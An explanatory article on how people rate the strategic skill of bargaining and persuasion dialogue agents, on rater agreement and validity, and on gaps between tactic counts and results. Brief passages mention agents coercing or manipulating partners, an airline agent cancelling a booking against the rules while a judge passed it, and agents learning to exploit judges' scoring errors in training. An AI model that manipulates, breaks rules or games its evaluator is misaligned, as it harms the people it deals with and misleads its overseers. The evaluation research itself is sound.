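# Human rating scales for the strategic skill of dialogue agents: level descriptions, rater agreement and the difference between tactics and results

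## What strategy ratings are and why people collect them

A strategy rating is a score that a person gives a dialogue agent for how skilfully it pursues its goal. The rater reads a dialogue or a single reply and picks a number, often from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what each number means. Researchers collect these ratings mostly for agents that bargain, sell or persuade, because such agents need more than fluent, polite replies to reach their goals.

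The dialogue agents rated for strategy are goal-directed, which means they start a conversation with an aim of their own and everything they say should bring it closer, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers whatever the user asks. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent acts, usually by speaking, then observes the partner's response and uses it to choose the next action. The paper's four test settings are role-played social situations, emotional support, persuading someone to give part of a $2 payment to charity, and haggling over second-hand goods.

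*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separates a strategic decision, such as proposing $50 for a bicycle, from the sentence that expresses it. The bargaining programs built for the paper use one component to choose the move and another to word it. A rater sees only the words and must infer the decision from them.

### Why the skill is hard to score

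A negotiation has no answer key to mark it against. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) points out that most social interactions lack an objective ground truth, which is why evaluators so often rely on a language model's opinion. The paper instead replaces open conversation with 22 games whose rules determine who won. Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) explains that an oracle is the mechanism that decides whether a run of a program was correct. Deployed services usually lack an oracle, whereas a benchmark has one because somebody wrote down the right end state in advance.

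Private goals make results even harder to judge. A seller who takes $15 has done badly if she was hoping for $18 and well if she would have settled for $10, and a rater may not be able to tell which from the transcript alone.

The result also depends on the partner, at least as much as on the agent under test. In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an agent tried to get another model to accept its preferred meeting slot. When the agent used persuasion, two of the target models, gemma-4-31b-it and gpt-5.4-mini, accepted that slot in 47–62% of runs, while claude-sonnet-4-6 accepted it in under 1%. The same agent could therefore look very good or very bad at persuasion depending on its partner. The *SocialGym* tournament addresses this by having every model play every role against all the others.

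### SOTOPIA

Much of the research on rating social skill uses *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a role-play environment for language models and people. Two agents share a scenario, and each receives a character and a goal that the other cannot see. They take turns, and at each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. Strangers see nothing of each other's profile, while friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except secrets. There are 40 characters and 90 scenarios, each with five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

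Afterwards, a judge scores each agent on seven aspects of performance, called dimensions, each with its own scale. The judge may be a person or a language model, and both get the same instructions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
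| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information it gained |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept hidden what it meant to hide |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Harm or benefit to the relationship and to its standing |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of social norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |

A score of zero means different things in different rows. It is the worst possible score for goal completion, the best possible for secrets and social rules, and a sign of no change for relationship and financial benefit. These differences affect the plain average of the seven raw scores, which researchers often report, as *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) does alongside goal completion. A flawless agent would average 40/7, or about 5.7, rather than 10. So when Chen and colleagues report an overall score of 3.91 for a model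 whose goal score is 8.66, the two figures are closer than they look.

That 8.66 comes from SOTOPIA's hard subset, where people once clearly outscored models. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 4.85 there for goal completion when paired with people, while people paired with each other scored 6.15. The partners and the judge have changed since, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but current models clearly do well on the test. It is less clear whether they would do as well outside it. *SocialArena* (2026) warns that benchmarks based on role-play may systematically overestimate social intelligence.

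None of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions measures strategy. Goal completion comes closest, but it measures the result. SOTOPIA's human raters, who first had to pass a paid qualification task, also judge it with privileged information, because they see both agents' goals. Researchers who want to score the skill itself have to add a scale. In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rate how strategic an agent's responses were, from 1 to 5.

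### The item tracker sale

In one of Feng and colleagues' case studies, Benjamin lists a Tile Mate, a tag for finding lost belongings, for $20. His private goal is to get more than $17.30. Donovan says that $20 is a bit steep and offers $14. Benjamin replies that he understands and that the tracker has been useful and reliable enough to justify $20, then asks, "How about we compromise at $17.50?"

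The prices come from formulas rather than human judgements of value. For their dataset of bargaining over real Craigslist advertisements, He and colleagues set the buyer's private target at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 of the listing price. At 0.7, a $20 listing gives a target of $14. Zhou and colleagues reused such targets for the buyers in their bargaining scenarios. For the sellers, they divided the listing price by one plus a random markup, and a markup of about 15.6% turns $20 into $17.30. Donovan has therefore opened at the price he hopes to pay. GPT-4 sometimes did the same in 2023. With a target of $454, it opened at $454, so further haggling could only raise the price. People in the same position opened at $400 and often closed below $454.

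A rater who scores the tactics in Benjamin's reply, meaning its recognisable moves, can reward several. Benjamin acknowledges the buyer's position, defends a high reference price and proposes a compromise that sounds fair and still meets his hidden goal. Feng and colleagues call the reply expert-level for these reasons.

A rater who scores the reply's likely effect might give it only a 3. Benjamin has come down $2.50 in one step and can drop only 20 cents more before he misses his goal. If Donovan now proposes to split the difference between $14 and $17.50, the price will be $15.75 and Benjamin will miss it. This rater might have preferred a first counter-offer of $19. Researchers can test this kind of forecast with rollouts, in which a program simulates the rest of the conversation several times from that point and the researcher averages the results.

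The third possibility is to ignore the talk and score the final price. He et al. use a simple formula that sets the seller's utility to 1 at the listing price and 0 at the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target. Here those two points are $20 and $17, so a sale at $17.50 gives Benjamin (17.50 − 17) / (20 − 17), or about 0.17, and a sale at $15.75 gives him about −0.42. His reply is the same in both cases. The case study stops at that reply and gives no final price, so his actual score is unknown.

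Chen and colleagues ran what appears to be the same sale many times with a model as the buyer, and their results show that the opening move alone does not determine the score. In ten runs under their new method, the buyer opened below $14, and all ten ended in a deal at between $14.50 and $16, well under Benjamin's $17.30. In two runs under a more conventional setup, the buyer also opened low, but the talks ended without a sale. The goal scores were about 8 in the first group and 3 in the second. These dozen runs are weak evidence of how often low offers work, because there are so few of them and the role was picked because the new method did well in it.

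### Agreement and validity

A rubric is the set of written instructions for scoring, covering what to rate, which scales to use and what each level means. A level description, or anchor, explains what earns a particular score, often with an example. A rubric for Benjamin's sale could include tactics, likely effect and final price as separate dimensions. If its only question is "How strategic was the reply?", each rater has to choose which of these to judge, and two careful raters can give a 5 and a 3 without either having misread the dialogue.

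Rater agreement, or reliability, is the extent to which different raters give the same dialogue the same score. Raters can agree on a ranking but still give different scores. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026), three automated judges scored the same SOTOPIA dialogues for goal completion. All three ranked the four systems in the same order, but they gave the best system scores of 5.6, 4.2 and 5.3.

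Validity is how well the scores measure what their users say they measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out several components of validity, and two bear directly on strategy ratings. Content validity is how fully the scores cover the relevant aspects of the skill, and predictive validity is how well they predict the observable results the skill should produce. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual failure of content validity, an evaluation that covers "only an easily measurable subset" of its subject. Tactics that anyone can spot in the text are one such subset of strategic skill.

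Agreement between raters does not settle the matter, as an invented example shows. Four sellers answer the same $14 offer, each aiming, like Benjamin, for more than $17.30, and two raters score the replies.

| Seller's reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy, praise for the tracker, a "fair" compromise at $17.50 | 5 | 5 | Sold at $15.75 |
| A mention of another interested buyer, then $18 | 4 | 4 | No sale |
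| "I can do $18." | 2 | 2 | Sold at $18 |
| "The price is $20." | 1 | 1 | Sold at $19 |

The raters agree perfectly, but the two replies they liked best missed the goal and the two they liked least met it. Four sales are too few to prove anything about tactics in general, and the first two sellers may have met tougher buyers. Still, an agreement statistic computed from the two columns of ratings would be perfect whatever outcomes the last column showed. More raters wouldn't help if they all shared the same taste for visible technique, because averaging removes random error but not shared bias. The scores fail as a measure of who can sell a tracker, though they may still be a valid measure of something more modest, such as how many bargaining moves a reader can recognise.

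Im found the same pattern in real data, using an automated judge instead of people. Across 2,160 customer-service episodes, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it rated an episode twice, but its verdict matched the benchmark's check of the final database in only 56.2% of episodes, not much better than a coin flip. In one episode, the judge passed a smooth and courteous conversation in which an airline agent cancelled a booking against the rules.

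In the *SocialGym* games, He and colleagues found a smaller gap. An automated judge using SOTOPIA's dimensions agreed with the actual result in 92.5% of comparisons between two players. This is probably because the winner is usually obvious from a game's transcript, whereas a judge can tell who did better in a bargaining dialogue only by knowing what each side wanted.

### What people use the ratings for

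People most often use strategy ratings to compare agents. Feng and colleagues report an average rating of 4.06 for their agent's responses and 3.41 for an earlier agent's. Other studies skip the numbered scale and ask which of two agents did better. In *UP-NRPA* (2026), a study of planning in dialogue, three expert annotators each reviewed 50 scenarios, and a majority vote decided the result on each dimension. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), people choose the dialogue they find more persuasive, and a language model separately estimates the effect on a simulated partner, turn by turn, as willingness to donate.

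People also rate dialogues to find out whether a model can do the rating instead, largely because human rating is expensive. SOTOPIA's raters took 10 to 15 minutes per dialogue at $12.40 an hour, or about two to three dollars per rater for each dialogue. At that rate, having one person rate each of the 15,678 dialogues in the main experiment by Chen and colleagues would cost more than $30,000. So researchers have people score a sample, compare the model's scores with theirs, and use the model to score the rest if the match is close enough.

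Once a model can produce the scores with few resources, they can serve as rewards in training. Feng and colleagues simulated continuations of dialogues, scored them with SOTOPIA's scoring system, and combined the scores with weights of 0.5 for goal completion, 0.3 for relationship and 0.2 for knowledge. They then calculated a reward for each utterance and asked human experts whether the credit it received looked fair. An agent trained on such rewards will learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores as skilful, so scoring errors matter more here than in a comparison table.

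The last use concerns safety. Zhou and colleagues warn that models that learn to persuade or negotiate with people may end up manipulating them, and a strategy rating is one way to look for that ability. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, the two more pliable target models took the other side's preferred slot in 73–79% of runs under coercion, while claude-sonnet-4-6 did so in 13%. These counts measure how often the pressure worked, and a person reading the dialogues could add how it worked. But a rating that mostly reflects visible technique is risky for this purpose, because an agent that talks plainly and nearly always gets its way would receive a low score.

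## A published five-level scale and what its wording rewards

Five experts rated replies for Feng and colleagues using a short written scale. The replies came from two agents. One was trained with SAVOIR, a new method for teaching a small language model to handle SOTOPIA's role-played conversations, and the other with an earlier method, Sotopia-RL. For each reply, the experts judged "how strategically sophisticated the agent's response is in achieving its social goal".

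| Score | Level description | What the rater has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Expert-level strategy with multiple tactical elements (anchoring, framing, timing)" | How many tactics the reply contains |
| 4 | "Clear strategic intent with effective execution" | Whether the aim is clear and the agent pursues it well |
| 3 | "Basic strategy present but execution could be improved" | Whether there is a strategy, and what is wrong with its execution |
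| 2 | "Minimal strategic thinking, mostly reactive" | How much thought lies behind the reply, and who is leading the conversation |
| 1 | "No discernible strategy, counterproductive to goals" | Whether any strategy is visible, and whether the reply does harm |

Anchoring here means the bargaining tactic of naming a figure early so that the other side judges later figures against it. It is unrelated to the anchors of a rating scale. Framing means describing the facts in a way that suits the speaker, and timing means choosing when to make an offer or a threat.

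### A different question at each level

An agent moves from 3 to 4 on this scale by carrying out its strategy better, and from 4 to 5 by using more tactics. Suppose a seller answers Donovan's $14 offer for the item tracker with "I can do $18." This reply uses one tactic at most, so it can't earn a 5. Raters applying the scale as written could give it a 4 because the counter-offer is firm and well judged, a 3 because the strategy is basic and lacks any argument for the price, or a 2 because the seller only reacts to an offer.

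The word "effective" in level 4 could mean that the agent performed the move skilfully or that the move worked, and a rater who sees only the reply can't know whether it worked.

The description of level 5 doesn't mention execution or effect. A rater could treat the scale as cumulative, so that a 5 requires everything a 4 requires plus several tactics. The opening instruction mentions achieving the goal, which favours this reading. A rater could also read each level's description on its own, in which case an elaborate reply earns a 5 even if it will probably lose the sale. On either reading, the seller who says "I can do $18" gets no more than a 4, no matter how often he sells at that price.

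Level 1 describes someone who has no strategy and also hurts his own interests, but these two faults often occur separately. A seller who blurts out his lowest price has both. A seller who flatters the buyer, invents a rival and sets a deadline, and so drives the buyer away, has a strategy, but a counterproductive one. No level describes him, so raters could give him a 3 for poor execution or a 5 for the number of his tactics. Level 2 treats reacting as a weakness, though letting the other side name the first price can be a deliberate choice, and often a good one.

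SOTOPIA's goal completion scale uses one criterion. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, the paper that introduced the earlier method, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) told their raters that a higher score means more progress towards the agent's goal. A 9 therefore means more progress than a 6, whereas a 5 for strategy differs in kind from a 4. They also gave the raters worked examples and had them score five practice conversations, discuss their differences and agree on a score for each.

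### The tracker and the phone

Two negotiations in an appendix show what Feng and colleagues regard as strategic skill. The researchers chose them to illustrate SAVOIR's reward model, the program that scores each utterance during training, rather than the experts' ratings. But their analyses of the negotiations use much the same vocabulary as the scale.

The first is Benjamin's offer to sell the tracker at $17.50. Feng and colleagues praise its tactics and count his defence of the $20 price as anchoring. The anchor is weaker than it sounds, because Benjamin calls $20 justified and gives it up in the next sentence. Feng and colleagues also note that $17.50 exceeds his hidden target, but Donovan has yet to answer the offer.

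The second negotiation is longer. William wants a Samsung Galaxy S8 for less than $500, and Ava is selling six unused phones from her company. He suggests about $450, she asks for $550, and he proposes the midpoint, $500. Ava mentions another buyer who is interested at $550. William then lowers his offer to $480, payable today, and adds that otherwise he will probably keep looking. She offers $510. He says this is still too much, repeats that he can pay $480 right away, and says he will have to pass if she refuses.

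Feng and colleagues credit this last message with acknowledging Ava's concession, returning firmly to $480, adding time pressure and presenting a credible exit. They write that these moves together force the seller's decision. They also point out that other reward models often misclassify a threat to walk away as uncooperative behaviour. That is a fair complaint, since such threats are common in ordinary bargaining.

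The example ends before Ava decides, so it doesn't show whether the message works. If she accepts $480, or offers $495 and William takes it, he reaches his goal. If she refuses, he either leaves without a phone or pays $510 and misses his goal.

Ava may not give in. William made nearly the same threat in his previous message, but kept talking when she replied with $510. He has also offered $500 himself, so she knows he can pay more than $480. Feng and colleagues call the tactic a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", which is what a party will do if the talks fail. William says he will search elsewhere, but nothing in the exchange suggests that he has found another phone.

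A rater who counts moves will give William's message a 5, but one who judges how likely the message is to get him a phone for under $500 might prefer a plain offer of $495, which is only $15 below Ava's price and within his limit.

But the reward model doesn't simply reward smooth talk. In another case study, Sophia thanks her partner warmly for his suggestions about her back pain and then asks for separate beds. Feng and colleagues report that other models scored this highly for its politeness, while SAVOIR's scored it as neutral because the request could feel like a rejection. They count her practical goal as achieved, although this example also stops before her partner replies.

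### What the experts' scores show

On the 14 scenarios in SOTOPIA's hard subset, the experts gave SAVOIR's replies an average of 4.06 (standard deviation 0.72) and Sotopia-RL's an average of 3.41 (0.85). Both agents start from the same language model with 7 billion parameters, but they differ in how they learn which utterances were good. For Sotopia-RL, GPT-4o estimates, from the finished dialogue, how much each utterance contributed to the result, while SAVOIR estimates what each utterance makes likely to happen next.

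When the same experts compared the two reward models directly, they preferred SAVOIR's in 67.1% of comparisons on how fairly it gave credit and in 62.9% on how well it spotted utterances that prepare later success. They preferred the earlier model in 15.7% of comparisons on each question and called the rest ties. The question about credit focuses more on results than the strategy scale does, because it asks which utterances "genuinely contribute to goal achievement". The question about preparing later success again uses tactics as examples, such as building rapport and establishing anchors.

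These percentages correspond to 47, 44 and 11 out of 70, the number of ratings that five raters would produce if each judged all 14 scenarios once. The strategy averages also fit 70 ratings, with totals of 284 and 239 points, so the comparison probably rests on 70 ratings per agent. Feng and colleagues report p < 0.01 for the difference, but the strength of that result depends on whether the sample size is taken as 70 ratings or 14 scenarios.

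Feng and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which they call moderate. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would give and 1 means perfect agreement. They give only this one figure for the whole study, so it is unclear how closely raters agreed on the strategy ratings and how closely on the two comparisons.

Different mixtures of ratings can also produce a mean of 4.06. Twenty 5s, thirty-four 4s and sixteen 3s would give that mean and the right standard deviation, but so would other mixtures. The mixture matters because the criterion changes from level to level. SAVOIR may have improved on the earlier agent's score by carrying out its strategies better, which turns 3s into 4s, or by fitting more tactics into a reply, which turns 4s into 5s. The averages don't show which happened. On this scale, an agent whose every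 reply was simple and effective would average at most 4.00, just below SAVOIR.

Longer replies have more room for tactics, and training can make replies longer. Yu and colleagues found that their Sotopia-RL agent used about 77 words per utterance, compared with 37 for a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's dialogues. Length alone doesn't earn a 5, since the experts gave Sotopia-RL only 3.41. But without knowing how long SAVOIR's replies were, it is hard to say whether length contributed to the gap.

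### Ratings beside goal scores

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-4o score whole dialogues for goal completion. They compared the two agents on the same hard scenarios, with each agent talking to GPT-4o, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and to a copy of itself (self-play).

| Measure | Scale | Sotopia-RL | SAVOIR | Gain | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy rating by experts | 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 4.06 | 0.65 | 16% |
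| Goal completion, GPT-4o as partner | 0 to 10 | 6.68 | 7.18 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Goal completion, Claude 4.5 Sonnet as partner | 0 to 10 | 6.54 | 6.64 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Goal completion, self-play | 0 to 10 | 7.81 | 7.93 | 0.12 | 1% |

Feng and colleagues report the rating gain as 19.1% and the gain with GPT-4o as 7.5%, dividing each gain by the earlier agent's score. These percentages cannot be compared directly because the rating scale starts at 1 and the goal scale at 0. If the rating levels ran from 0 to 4, the same replies would average 3.06 and 2.41, and the gain would be 27%.

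Dividing each gain by the width of its scale avoids this problem. The rating gain is then 16%, and the goal gains are 5% with GPT-4o and 1% in self-play. Dividing instead by the room left above the earlier agent's score gives 41% for the rating, 15% for the goal score with GPT-4o and about 5% for the goal score in self-play. By either method, the ratings rose roughly three times as much as the goal scores did with GPT-4o, and the difference is larger in self-play.

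This doesn't prove that the experts overrated SAVOIR. A quarter of the strategy scale need not represent as much improvement as a quarter of the goal scale, and a better reply may change the final result only a little if the partner is stubborn. The two gains would be easier to compare if each were expressed in standard deviations. The rating gain is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by convention, but Feng and colleagues give no standard deviations for the goal scores.

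The goal gains are uncertain. Feng and colleagues got the 6.68 for Sotopia-RL by retraining it with the original code and the same hardware limits as their own agent. This is a reasonable way to compare two training methods, but Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 with GPT-4o as the partner, 0.01 below SAVOIR's score. Sotopia-RL beats four rival methods in Yu and colleagues' results but trails all four in the newer comparison, although the rivals' scores are unchanged. The retrained agent is therefore probably weaker than the original. If the experts rated its replies, the gap in strategy ratings may be too wide as well.

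Elsewhere in their paper, Yu and colleagues list 7.39 for what appears to be the same test, so the score can move by 0.22 without any change of method, which is more than the 0.12 gain in self-play. The self-play score of 7.81 and the average of 3.80 over all seven dimensions are also identical to those that Yu and colleagues report for Sotopia-RL with a different partner, the model that imitates GPT-4o. If the self-play figures come from that test, the 0.12 gain compares two agents that faced different partners.

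A half-point gain in GPT-4o's scores could also be much smaller in human ratings. When Yu and colleagues asked people to score goal completion without knowing which method had produced a dialogue, the raters gave Sotopia-RL 5.89, while GPT-4o gave it 7.81. Sotopia-RL's lead over a version trained on goal completion alone shrank from 0.60 with GPT-4o's scores to 0.09 with human scores.

There is still a good case for SAVOIR, which may simply have learned tactics that work. The experts rated both agents on the same scale, so a generally harsh or lenient rater would have affected both scores. A rater who liked visible tactics, however, would still have favoured whichever agent displayed more of them. The goal scores rose in all three comparisons, though only slightly in two. The method also values an utterance by the results of simulated continuations, so it doesn't reward the agent merely for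 using more tactics.

Feng and colleagues do not report a dialogue-by-dialogue comparison of ratings and results, which would show whether replies rated 5 came from conversations with higher goal scores than replies rated 3. If each agent contributed one dialogue per scenario, there would be 28 to compare. The averages are weak evidence because there are only two agents, and even two unrelated measures would rank the same one higher half the time.

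## Deciding what to measure and how many scales to use

Researchers use the word "strategic" in at least five ways.

| Meaning | What the rater looks for | Least the rater has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tactics | Recognisable moves that suit the moment | One reply and what came before it |
| Planning | Early moves that later ones depend on | The whole dialogue |
| Modelling the partner | Signs that the agent knows what the partner wants or expects | One reply and the partner's real preferences |
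| Adapting | A change of approach after the partner resists or reveals something | The turns before and after the change |
| Raising the chance of success | Whether the reply leaves the agent better placed to reach its goal | One reply, what came before it and the agent's goal |

Published scales favour different meanings of "strategic". In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) asked raters how strategic a reply was "given the agent context and the goal of maximizing performance", which suggests judging the reply by its chance of success. In *SI-Bench*, Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025) reserve the top score for replies that steer the conversation and convey "social value and personal charisma". A blunt refusal that wins the deal could therefore get full marks on the first scale but half marks or less on the second.

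The range of tactics is the easiest of the five to score, because raters can tick moves off a list instead of judging their quality. *NegotiationToM* (2024) uses such a list for negotiations between campers over food, water and firewood. Its labels include small talk and arguing from personal need, and "Hello, I need supplies for the trip!" counts as non-strategic. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), active listening and sympathetic questions made up 30% of people's bargaining strategies but under 5% of each model's. These percentages measure style, not whether the listening got anyone a better price.

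Planning is harder to see in a transcript. Suppose a seller asks early on why the buyer wants the item tracker, learns that he flies on Friday, and three turns later holds out for $18 because few other sellers can deliver in time. The transcript would be the same whether she planned this or just noticed her chance, so raters can judge whether the early question helped her make the later demand, but not whether she asked it with that demand in mind.

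### Counting steps of reasoning

Game theorists define sophistication more exactly, as the number of steps of "what will they think I will do" reasoning a player does. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) applies two such models to language models. In the level-k model, a level-0 player ignores what others might do. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 player instead expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 players.

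The standard example is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore names 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. A level-k player names 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0, the game's equilibrium, as k grows. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 player who expects equal numbers of the two lower levels predicts an average of 41.7 and names 27.8.

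The formula can also convert a guess into a depth of reasoning. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) lists average guesses of 35.13 for people in a laboratory, 23.08 for newspaper readers and 17.15 for game theorists, which correspond to 0.87, 1.91 and 2.63 steps. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) says that people typically manage one or two steps even when they have plenty of time.

Reasoning more steps ahead does not always win. Two thirds of the laboratory group's average is 23.4, so a level-2 guess would have come within about 1 of the target, a level-1 guess would have missed by 10 and the equilibrium guess by 23. The best player thinks one step further than the others, which requires knowing who the others are.

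The same holds in a rough version of the tracker sale. A level-0 buyer names the price he wants to pay. A level-1 buyer expects the seller to split the difference with the $20 listing, so he opens at $8 if he wants to pay $14. A level-2 seller assumes every buyer does this, and takes an offer of $14 to mean the buyer expects to pay $17. The seller would be wrong about Donovan, who hopes to pay $14.

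Depth of reasoning is poorly suited to a rating scale. In the number game, it can be inferred from a player's guess, but in a negotiation a seller at any level could say "I can do $18". Depth also varies with the set-up. In a version of the game with a target of 0.8 times the average, GPT-4, now an old model, reasoned 0.25 steps deep when asked directly and 1.89 steps deep when *K-Level Reasoning*'s method prompted it to think about the other players. *CHBench* (2025) therefore describes each model by a distribution over levels, which shifts upwards when the model can draw on earlier rounds. Researchers who want to measure an agent's depth of reasoning should have it play such games instead of asking raters to judge it.

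### Understanding a partner without gaining from it

An agent that understands its partner does not necessarily bargain better. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had a language model play both buyer and seller of a car. The two sides negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery time and warranty, and each side had private weights for the importance of each term. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They rescaled the results so that 0 is the point at which a side would walk away and 1 is its ideal contract.

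The agents understood the summaries. A second model checked each belief about the partner that they stated in their written reasoning against the partner's five most important terms. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time, while sellers improved more slowly.

The knowledge did not help the seller. When only the seller had it, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 22%. The seller's loss is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but these averages may cover only talks that ended in a deal, as those in the paper's second experiment do. If so, counting each failed talk as zero would cancel the buyer's gain, and the seller's average would fall from 0.39 to 0.31.

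To see what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues scored each change of offer in two ways. The first is the concession, or how far the agent moved towards what it believed the partner wanted:

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

Here Δ is the change in the offer on one term, as a fraction of that term's range, and d is +1 if the agent believes the partner wants more of it and −1 if less. The sum runs over the terms that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the partner. The second score is the agent's gain on its own K most important terms:

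g = (1/K) Σ s × Δ

where s is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent itself prefers. Take a seller who cares most about a high price and a late delivery date. If he cuts the price by 0.2 of its range and asks for nothing, c is 0.2 and g is (−0.2 + 0)/2, or −0.1. If he makes the same cut but moves delivery 0.4 later, g is (−0.2 + 0.4)/2, or +0.1. The first seller gives way and the second trades.

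The agents mostly gave way. On turns with a concession, g was usually near zero or negative, and it tended to be worst for the side with the extra information. Sellers gave up their preferred model or interior without getting a higher price in return, and the final price depended much more on the first figure named than on how much either side cared about price.

In the second experiment, each agent had to write down what it would give up, what it wanted in return and the resulting package before every offer. Cosentino and colleagues report that this made individual turns look more strategic. But the deals were no more efficient, and among informed pairs the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%. A rater who took a neat exchange as evidence of planning would have given these agents higher scores.

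Huang and colleagues found a similar gap using human raters and real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Models explained the other person's motives and then wrote a reply. For identifying motives, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 8.04 out of 10 and a human expert scored 5.68. For direct replies, the model scored 5.94 and the expert 6.40. The comparison with people is weak because a single graduate student wrote all the human answers. Still, a combined score would have put the two close together and hidden that the model was better at identifying motives while the expert was better at replying.

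These models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better. But *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (November 2026) still summarizes earlier research as showing that models are generally capable negotiators, but that persistent opponents can exploit them and that they concede where a person would hold out. A rubric should therefore score how well an agent understands its partner separately from how well it uses that understanding.

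### Revising a strategy

An agent's ability to adapt to its opponent also needs its own score. *Hierarchical Agenda Reasoning for Strategic Multi-Turn Dialogue Agents* introduces StrategicBench, a set of 30 negotiation tasks inspired by materials from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Reasoning models did better on these tasks than models trained only to follow instructions, but they failed to revise their strategy in response to the opponent. The paper's remedy is to keep the agent's goals separate from its current tactics, so the agent can drop a failed tactic without abandoning the goal. This led to more agreements, better outcomes and higher human ratings for conversation quality.

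The level descriptions for adapting must distinguish a new strategy from an adjustment to the old one. A seller who drops from $19 to $18.50 and then to $18 responds to the buyer every time but keeps the same strategy. He would change it if he asked what was holding the buyer back, learned that the buyer was worried about the battery, and offered a two-week return. An agent can be good at making adjustments but bad at changing its strategy. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an AI agent that trains other models adopted all 22 suggestions for carrying out its plan better and none of the 21 that would have changed the plan. That task involved no negotiation, but a rater who counted every response to feedback as adaptation would miss the same weakness in a seller.

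### One overall score or several

A single overall score is quick to give, and it lets raters reward skill that the designer did not foresee. It may be enough for choosing between two agents that will do the same job.

Several scores are better than one for finding out what an agent lacks. Kwon and colleagues had five experts rate replies from 1 to 5 on two scales, coherence and strategy, and reported an intraclass correlation of 0.82. In a task about dividing books, hats and balls, GPT-4 nearly matched the human replies on coherence (4.47 against 4.50) but scored further below them on strategy (4.04 against 4.39).

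Huang and colleagues, by contrast, combine language, effect on the relationship and strategy in one score. A reply gets 0 if its language is stiff, if it damages the relationship, or if its strategy doesn't suit the speaker's aims. A reply with a good strategy but stiff language therefore gets the same 0 as a fluent reply with a bad strategy. The three raters still reached a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement statistic on the same scale as kappa) of 0.712, which Huang and colleagues call acceptable. People can agree reasonably well on a score that mixes several qualities, so good agreement does not show that one scale is enough.

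### SalesLLM's four selling scores

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sell More, Play Less*, divide selling skill into four parts. Their benchmark, SalesLLM, has language models sell financial services and consumer goods to a simulated customer in 1,805 Chinese and English scenarios. Half of the final score is the customer's intention to buy at the end, which a trained classifier puts in one of five classes worth 2 to 10 points. The other half is a score from 0 to 10 that a language model gives for selling performance, based on these four parts:

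| Part of selling performance | What earns credit | Correlation of human and automated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal purchase commitment | The customer expresses willingness to buy in their own words | 0.86 |
| Concrete next step | The customer accepts a specific action, such as a scheduled follow-up | 0.79 |
| Information elicitation | The agent obtains facts it needs, such as the customer's budget or risk tolerance | 0.80 |
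| Objection resolution | The agent gives specific evidence, and the customer's later turns show less concern | 0.82 |

Credit always depends on what the customer says. An agent earns nothing for declaring the customer ready to buy, or for answering an objection fluently if the customer is just as worried afterwards. This helps avoid rewarding agents for only sounding skilled, but it also moves the rating closer to an outcome measure, since the first two parts describe what the customer did.

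The drawback is that the customer's character affects the score, so an agent can look more skilled than it is when the customer is easily persuaded. The average score across six models fell from 6.79 with the easiest customers to 4.98 with the most hostile. Su and colleagues also compared two simulated customers, one played by GPT-4o and one by a model they had trained on real sales dialogues. Across 15 selling agents, scores with the two customers correlated at only 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English.

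To test the automated scores, eight people rated 2,000 dialogues, 500 from each of four models. All eight worked for the company behind the benchmark and had experience in sales or sales operations. They first scored practice dialogues and discussed their disagreements. At least two raters then scored each dialogue, seeing only the transcript and the seller's goal. They gave an overall score from 0 to 10 and, for the study of the four parts, also scored each part separately, in random order.

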